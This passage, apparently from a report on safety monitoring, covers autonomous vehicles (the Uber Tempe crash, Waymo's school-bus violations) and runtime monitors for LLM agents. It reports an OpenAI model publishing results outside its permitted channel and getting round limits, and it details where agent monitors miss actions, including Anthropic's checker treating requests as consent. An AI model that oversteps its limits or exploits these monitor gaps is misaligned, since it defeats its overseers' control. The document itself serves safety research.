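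Psychologists call lapses like the operator's "automation complacency", which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less complacent in simple tasks. They are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so better automation can make the person monitoring it less reliable. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times.

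The 34% figure comes from one operator on one night, when she was apparently watching television, so it can't be used as an estimate for operators in general. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited her failure to watch the road first, then Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency. Uber's failures matter more to anyone designing the next test programme. Its rule against phone use had not worked, even though it had already dismissed nine people for breaking it.

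A second operator might have helped. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, nobody would be watching about 12% of the time. That share could be higher if they distracted each other or each relied on the other to watch, or lower if, as the NTSB suggests, a second person also reminds the first of their responsibilities.

People respond better to an alert than to a general duty to stay vigilant. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the software was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. Responding that quickly would have been too slow if an alert had sounded when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash. An alert at first detection would have left her 2.6 seconds to brake, but the software had then found only a "vehicle" outside the car's path, and an alert for every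 such vehicle would sound almost constantly.

### Stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves with no operator on board, but they can send a question to a remote agent when a situation is unclear. In the autumn of 2025, some began passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop and stay stopped while a bus displays its flashing red lights or stop arm. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), cameras on the buses recorded the violations, which were reported to the police.

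Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others on the road. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

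Waymo's own fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The monitoring worked, but the whole process took eight weeks from the first known case, and children continued to get on and off buses during that time.

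In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The recall was largely a formality, because all of them already had the fix. The fix prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way, and improved the cars' behaviour around buses in other ways.

### Whether the fix worked

The Austin school district wrote on 20 November that it had documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates. These five are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because Waymo had only begun to install it on 5 November and the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

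Later violations are harder to excuse. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the fix. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 violations, according to Blad, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four since the update. The count rose from 19 to 23 in two months, more slowly than in the autumn, even allowing for the winter holiday. This supports Waymo's claim that the fix improved the cars' behaviour, but the fix did not end the violations.

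The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

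These preliminary findings do not explain the agent's mistake. Complacency like that in Tempe is a less obvious explanation here, because the agent was asked a specific question and did not have to notice the problem unprompted. The agent still answered incorrectly, and the car acted on that answer. Changing how the car ranks staying stopped against getting out of the way does not correct a remote agent's error.

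The August software release may not explain every earlier case either. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad, and the release cannot have caused any that happened before August.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not reached a finding, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the Austin cases.

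The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year has passed since then. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. The real total would help show whether the rate fell, but Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says that NHTSA's filing hides it.

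Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA's recall report lists 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, by which time the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations.

### Suspend the service or fix the software?

In its November letter, the district asked Waymo to adopt a temporary operating rule that would keep its cars from driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district later said that Waymo had refused.

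The district's lawyer wrote that it could not let Waymo "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix." Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes her description of a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The hazard was serious, and Waymo had already told the district once that updates were in place. A halt would have worked whatever the cause. The incident on 12 January happened during the morning pick-up, so a halt at those hours would have prevented it even though the software fix did not.

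Waymo argued that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It told NHTSA that a car could detect and avoid people even while passing a bus. If Waymo's cars are safer, halting them could increase the risk, because some passengers would travel in cars driven by people instead. A software fix also protects children in every city and at any hour, including outside the usual bus times.

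The comparison with human drivers is plausible but hard to check. Waymo cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin and says its own cars meet thousands of school buses a week nationwide. Neither figure is a rate of violations per bus. The events of the morning of 12 January are evidence both for and against the comparison, since five human drivers passed the bus, but a Waymo car that had correctly stopped also drove on.

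A collision in California that month is similarly ambiguous. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the collision also shows that traffic around schools at those hours is dangerous even for a car that reacts quickly.

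The district had the better case for a temporary halt, at least until Waymo could show that the fix worked, but Waymo had a good argument against a permanent one. Cars that stay away from school buses produce no evidence of how they behave around them, though Waymo could have provided some by testing with hired buses on a closed road. It met the district in December to discuss collecting data on buses' light patterns, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). A narrower limit was also possible, such as keeping cars off streets with bus stops while buses were using them.

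### Who could see the problem, and how soon

| Problem | Who or what could observe it | How soon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tempe operator looked down repeatedly | Camera inside the car | At least 23 minutes before the crash | Nobody checked until afterwards |
| Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian | The software itself | Within half a second of first detecting her | It gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
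| Waymo's software drove past stopped buses | Bus cameras and Waymo's fleet data | First known case on 22 September, rising rate found in October | Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November |
| A remote agent gave the wrong answer | Bus cameras | As the car passed the bus | The district reported it afterwards |

Uber already had the information it needed about its operator, and more than 20 minutes to use it. A camera and a supervisor who received its pictures would have been enough to monitor the operator. But only software in the car or an attentive operator could have responded to the pedestrian in the few seconds available.

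In Austin, people outside Waymo were an important source of information. A school bus camera can show that a car passed illegally, but only after a child has been in danger. Fleet data, like the earlier count of missed pedestrians, would also come too late to protect that child.

Protecting that child takes a check in the car itself. One possible rule is that a car stopped for a school bus must stay there until the bus leaves or folds its stop arm, even if the software would otherwise move the car. On 12 January, though, the software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active. The car could have waited until two agents independently answered "No". The extra delay would annoy the drivers behind it, and two agents looking at the same poor picture could make the same mistake. But a needless wait does far less harm than passing a bus while a child is crossing.

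### What the operating organisation has to add

An organisation turns such rules into daily practice through its safety management system, the processes and habits by which it finds risks, controls them and checks that the controls work. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) sets out what an organisation should add to its existing system before an autonomous machine starts work at a site, such as a factory or a university campus.

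They assume that the organisation already has a safety management system to add to, but Uber's test division barely had one. It had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. Uber created a safety department after the crash and expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

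The first addition is local procedures. A manufacturer's manual covers machines in general, so the site needs its own maps, prohibited areas and step-by-step operating instructions. McDermid and Parsons want rules to ensure that a remote operator understands the machine's situation before commanding it. Such a rule might require a Waymo agent to check the bus's lights and stop arms in a live picture before answering, and to reply "not sure" if either is out of view.

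Limits on use also belong in the local procedures. They may be permanent, such as a ban on work outside certain hours, or temporary. McDermid and Parsons's example of a temporary limit is keeping a machine out of parts of the site after someone finds a fault in its autonomy. The Austin district asked for much the same thing, which is an ordinary safety measure by McDermid and Parsons's standards.

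Staff also need a way to report problems and learn what changed as a result. McDermid and Parsons warn that people will sometimes forget or ignore protective rules, so the organisation should plan for foreseeable misuse. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but nobody reported the Tempe operator. A company that relies on reports should also check regularly for violations and record the checks that find nothing, because otherwise it cannot tell whether violations are rare or unseen.

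In Austin, the reports came from a school district outside Waymo. McDermid and Parsons' proposals fit this case less well because a school district cannot ban a car from public roads the way a factory can ban a machine from its own floor. An operator on public roads therefore needs agreements with schools, police and bus companies that specify who receives a report and how soon the recipient must reply.

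Software updates need their own procedure. McDermid and Parsons call for steps that cover running mixed versions across a fleet and removing unwanted changes. Waymo's fleet ran mixed versions from 5 to 17 November, and people arguing about the five later violations needed to know which version each car was running. The company's recall report describes a new fix and does not mention returning to the software used before August. Going back might have been quicker once engineers had found the cause, but it could have brought back older faults.

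Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop the machine. McDermid and Parsons call for a chain of command in an accident and for procedures to switch off autonomy, but they do not say who may halt a service because of a warning. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to be suspended. That is an improvement, but a company can refuse a request, as Waymo refused the district's.

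A stronger procedure for school buses might work like this:

1. The district sends any video of a violation to a named duty manager at the company.
2. The duty manager, who has no responsibility for the number of rides, keeps the cars off streets with bus stops at bus times from the next school run, without waiting for engineers to find the cause.
3. Engineers find the cause and test a fix with real buses on a closed road.
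4. A safety manager who did not work on the fix decides whether to lift the limit, and explains the decision to the district.

This is only an illustration, and McDermid and Parsons report no trial of their framework that would show how well such arrangements work. The second step would sometimes restrict the service because of a single mistaken report, but only on a few streets for a few hours a day, and the duty manager could lift the restriction as soon as the video showed the mistake.

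## Software agents: enforcing written rules while the agent acts

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, and each use of a tool is a tool call. For example, an agent asked to tidy a shared drive lists the folders, writes a command that moves or deletes something, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it judges the task finished. A monitor for a software agent has to work with text, files and tool calls instead of speed, position and battery charge.

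This makes one part of monitoring easier. Uber's test car kept moving while its software held back the brakes, but a tool call has no effect until a computer runs it. A monitor can hold each call until it has finished checking, so a blocked deletion removes no files. Other parts are harder because a software agent has few of the physical limits that let engineers calculate how far the cart could get before the monitor's next check. A single command can delete one file or the whole drive, and people can ask the agent for almost anything.

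### A rule for deleting files

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has three parts: an event that starts the check, one or more conditions, and an enforcement. If the event occurs and every condition is true, the program stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action, or tells the language model that it has broken a rule and has it choose again, depending on the enforcement the rule specifies.

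This rule covers deletions. It combines conditions from Wang and colleagues and from Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*:

```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
    !is_temp_file
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

PythonREPL is the tool that runs the agent's Python code, and the exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space. If its code deletes a temporary file, the second condition is false and the deletion goes ahead. If its code deletes last year's invoices, both conditions are true, and the user has to approve the deletion first. (AgentSpec's keyword "trigger" covers only the event. A monitor's trigger in the usual sense is the event and the conditions together.)

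Somebody has to write each condition as a short program. If the first condition recognises only some of the commands that delete files, the rule misses the others. The rule also doesn't take into account what the user asked for. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that operate a computer, includes a request to clear YouTube entries from a browsing history that also contains other entries. Deleting the whole history would complete the task but also destroy records the user wanted to keep. A general rule about deletions would treat this the same as deleting only the YouTube entries.

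### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule for each category. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them. In two categories, none of the programs contained the fault the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs in the other categories, or 91%. Of the 31 programs they missed, 22 were in the category for programs that can leak information through side effects such as timing.

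The researchers, standing in for the user, then reviewed the 333 flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless. So 17% of the alarms were false, even though every instruction was meant to be risky. The test included no ordinary programming, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

They also tested rules on a household robot and on a self-driving system, and had o1, a language model from OpenAI, write rules for all three agents:

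| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Flagged 91% of risky programs | Flagged 87% of risky programs |
| Household robot | No hazardous task completed in any of ten categories | 96% of alarms correct, 71% of hazards caught |
| Driving | Obeyed the law in all eight scenarios | Obeyed the law in five of eight |

The rules slightly reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took about three milliseconds or less, while an average programming task took 25 seconds. The main delay comes when a rule requires the agent to ask the user and wait for an answer.

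The o1 figures for the robot are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues also give 96% as the share of hazards caught. The mistakes are more informative than the totals. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rules for sensitive files sometimes covered only the files named in its examples, and one of its speed limits applied only in the fast lane. Each of these rules looks reasonable on its own, so finding the mistake requires comparing the rule with the original requirement.

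Other evidence also suggests that translation is a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

### The same approach on other tasks

Ma and colleagues retested expert-written AgentSpec rules on runs based on the same programming and robot benchmarks and got much worse results. The programming rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 safe ones, so almost half of the alarms were false. The robot rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported that no hazards got through.

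The two robot results are not directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues counted hazards that the original rules may never have addressed, such as gripping a fragile object too hard. They also made the safe programs resemble the unsafe ones, which would have increased false alarms. Even so, the retest shows how much a rule's success depends on who chooses the test cases.

Ma and colleagues revise the rules from experience. Users label runs as safe or unsafe, and a program looks for conditions that distinguish the misses from the false alarms. If a deletion rule keeps stopping the agent from removing temporary files, the program adds the exception shown in the rule above. If the rule misses a deletion made with a different command, the program adds that command. On tasks the program had not learned from, the revised rules caught 92% of unsafe programming runs with no false alarms. They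 caught 89% of unsafe robot runs, but one in five alarms was false. Ma and colleagues' headline results are better, but the headline robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data set, so they appear to include runs the program had learned from.

A company also has to check its rules again whenever it gives its agent a new tool. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules worked well on the tools they were written for but caught almost nothing on others. A rule that checks Slack messages, for example, does not apply to email.

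Monitors based on formal logic still raise false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they went off in 10 of 46 harmless office runs and 19 of 25 harmless banking runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an overall false-alarm rate of 29.3% for monitors of this kind. Systems are also hard to compare because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out, each comes with its own benchmark and most of the tests involve deliberate attacks. Such attacks are a different problem from an agent deleting the wrong folder through a misunderstanding.

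### What the agent does after a block

A software agent, unlike an aircraft with run-time assurance, usually has no trusted recovery function, so when an action is blocked, the same language model has to find another way to finish the task.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of enforcing company policy on agents in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The monitor intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the policy. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the policy. Once the monitor had blocked an action, the agents completed at best 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. With the checks, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

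These results come from two small models, each checking its own actions, so stronger models would probably recover more often. The design also undermined the blocking, because after three attempts in one turn the system let the last proposal through so that the test could continue. A real company would need to stop the task there and call a person.

*Soteria* (2026) gives the agent a better way to recover. A program checks the agent's plan against written rules before work starts. A monitor then blocks any tool call that breaks the rules, and the plan provides a route back to the task. On 207 tasks, agents using this system succeeded 1.7 times as often as those using the best alternatives, and never broke a rule. However, a language model derives the rules from the requirements, so the rules could be wrong even when the agent follows them.

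### Harm that lies in the sequence

A rule that checks each action separately can miss a harmful combination, even if every check is correct. Suppose an agent organises a surprise retirement party with a budget of $300, and a person must approve any order over $100. The agent orders a cake for $80, drinks for $95, decorations for $60 and a present for $90. None of these orders needs approval, but together they cost $325, which is $25 over budget.

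A rule that kept a running total of the orders would stop the fourth one. AgentSpec allows such a rule because its conditions can use the history of the run as well as the next action.

The same agent also emails everyone a weekly summary of the office calendar. It is allowed to read the entry for the party and to email all staff, but including that entry in the summary would reveal the surprise to the guest of honour. To prevent this, the monitor has to track where information came from, which a spending total doesn't show. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that anything derived from private information should be at least as private as the original. If someone has marked the party as private, the monitor can hold back any summary that mentions it. Ma and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent reads login details and then contacts an outside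 service.

Both solutions work only if somebody has thought of the total or the label. Neither helps if the agent gradually changes the task. It might conclude that a restaurant would be nicer, cancel the caterer, move the date and invite clients. Each action could be within its permissions, and only a comparison with the original request would reveal the problem. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests for failures of this sort, including rewritten goals, and notes that its default AgentSpec rules instead detect low-level operations such as deleting files or sending data. Dantas and colleagues conclude that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety in agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

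### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The company had given the model to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. The model did things that the tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it published results outside the company, although its instructions restricted it to an internal channel. In others, individual steps looked acceptable but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

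OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the incidents into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

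OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to reduce needless interruptions.

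This is good evidence that testing before use was not enough, because the company had every reason to test its model thoroughly and still missed these failures. Such gaps are likely in open-ended work. Even the small drone faced too many combinations of conditions to test, and nobody can list every request users might make or every file an agent might find.

The evidence that the new monitor works is weaker. OpenAI gives no rates for misses or false alarms, the replay did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and the company evaluated its own results. But limiting access at first helped regardless of the monitor's quality, because few people were using the model while the failures came to light.

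### When the monitor is another model

A monitor has to interpret language to judge whether a series of actions fits a request, and a list of conditions does this badly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore uses a second language model to check its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could bias its judgment.

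The check has two stages: a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about what was flagged. In tests on 10,000 real actions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

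In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the change's history. Anthropic has found no revision to the checker's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

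A 17% miss rate matters more in longer tasks. If a task includes five dangerous actions and the monitor independently has a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%. A false alarm rate of 0.4% means about four needless blocks per 1,000 harmless actions. Anthropic keeps these tolerable by letting the agent try another approach, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

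*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above 17%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the rate at 81%. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, so this figure doesn't apply to everyday use. The miss rate was higher partly because the checker does not examine file edits inside the user's project. Anthropic excludes these edits because users can review them later, but later review is little help if an edit has already taken effect.

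### The load on human reviewers

A person could instead approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a programming session, each tester received one request to approve a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Like the operator in Tempe, they were watching a system that rarely needed correction.

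Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. The gap is still too large to dismiss. The experiment also gives little support for adding a tired reviewer as a second safeguard, since the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the checker let through.

Careless approval would also damage Ma and colleagues' method, because it learns from users' judgements. If people approve dangerous actions out of habit, the program will treat those actions as safe and loosen the rules.

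People seem to review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. For example, a plan for a party would show the total cost and the guest list on one page, while separate requests would show a cake, then some drinks. This suggests that people should approve plans and unusual steps, while software handles routine checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

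### Permissions as operating procedures

For a software agent, limits on access serve many of the purposes that operating procedures serve for a drone or a car. A drone's crew has to remember to stay within 2.4 kilometres of the pad, but an agent without a password for the payroll system can't open it, whatever its instructions say. The limit has to lie outside the agent, as *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* recommends, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not open payroll".

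The table applies such limits to the shared drive and the party. The examples are illustrative:

| Limit | Example | What remains to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can read the invoices but not change them | Where it sends the contents |
| A separate workspace | It tidies a copy of the drive | Whether the result is what the user wanted |
| Few passwords | Its account opens only the calendar and the ordering site | Misuse of those two services |
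| A fixed budget | It pays with a card that holds $300 | Whether it buys the right things |
| An absolute ban | It cannot email anyone outside the company | Private information sent to colleagues |
| Approval by a person | Someone checks the plan before it changes the live drive | Departures from the plan |

Developers already combine several of these approaches. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes running low-risk actions automatically, blocking unacceptable ones, and sending uncertain ones to a person. Claude Code lets its agent read files freely and sends riskier actions to the checker, and administrators can add bans that a user's request doesn't override. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to *ActPlane* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also use simple pattern-matching rules like AgentSpec's.

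Tight limits make an agent less useful, and someone has to widen them for each new kind of task. They also don't prevent an agent from using its permitted access in ways the user didn't intend. For example, an agent allowed to delete files in a folder can still delete the wrong ones. A monitor is hardest to replace for this kind of behaviour, which is also the kind that Anthropic's checker most often classifies incorrectly.

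It therefore makes sense to limit the harm done when the monitor misses a wrong action. If "delete" moves files to a recycle bin that the agent has no permission to empty, a wrong deletion takes a few minutes to reverse. The monitor can then let most deletions through, and the user has to approve only requests to empty the bin. An email to the whole office can't be undone this way, so it should be checked before it goes out.
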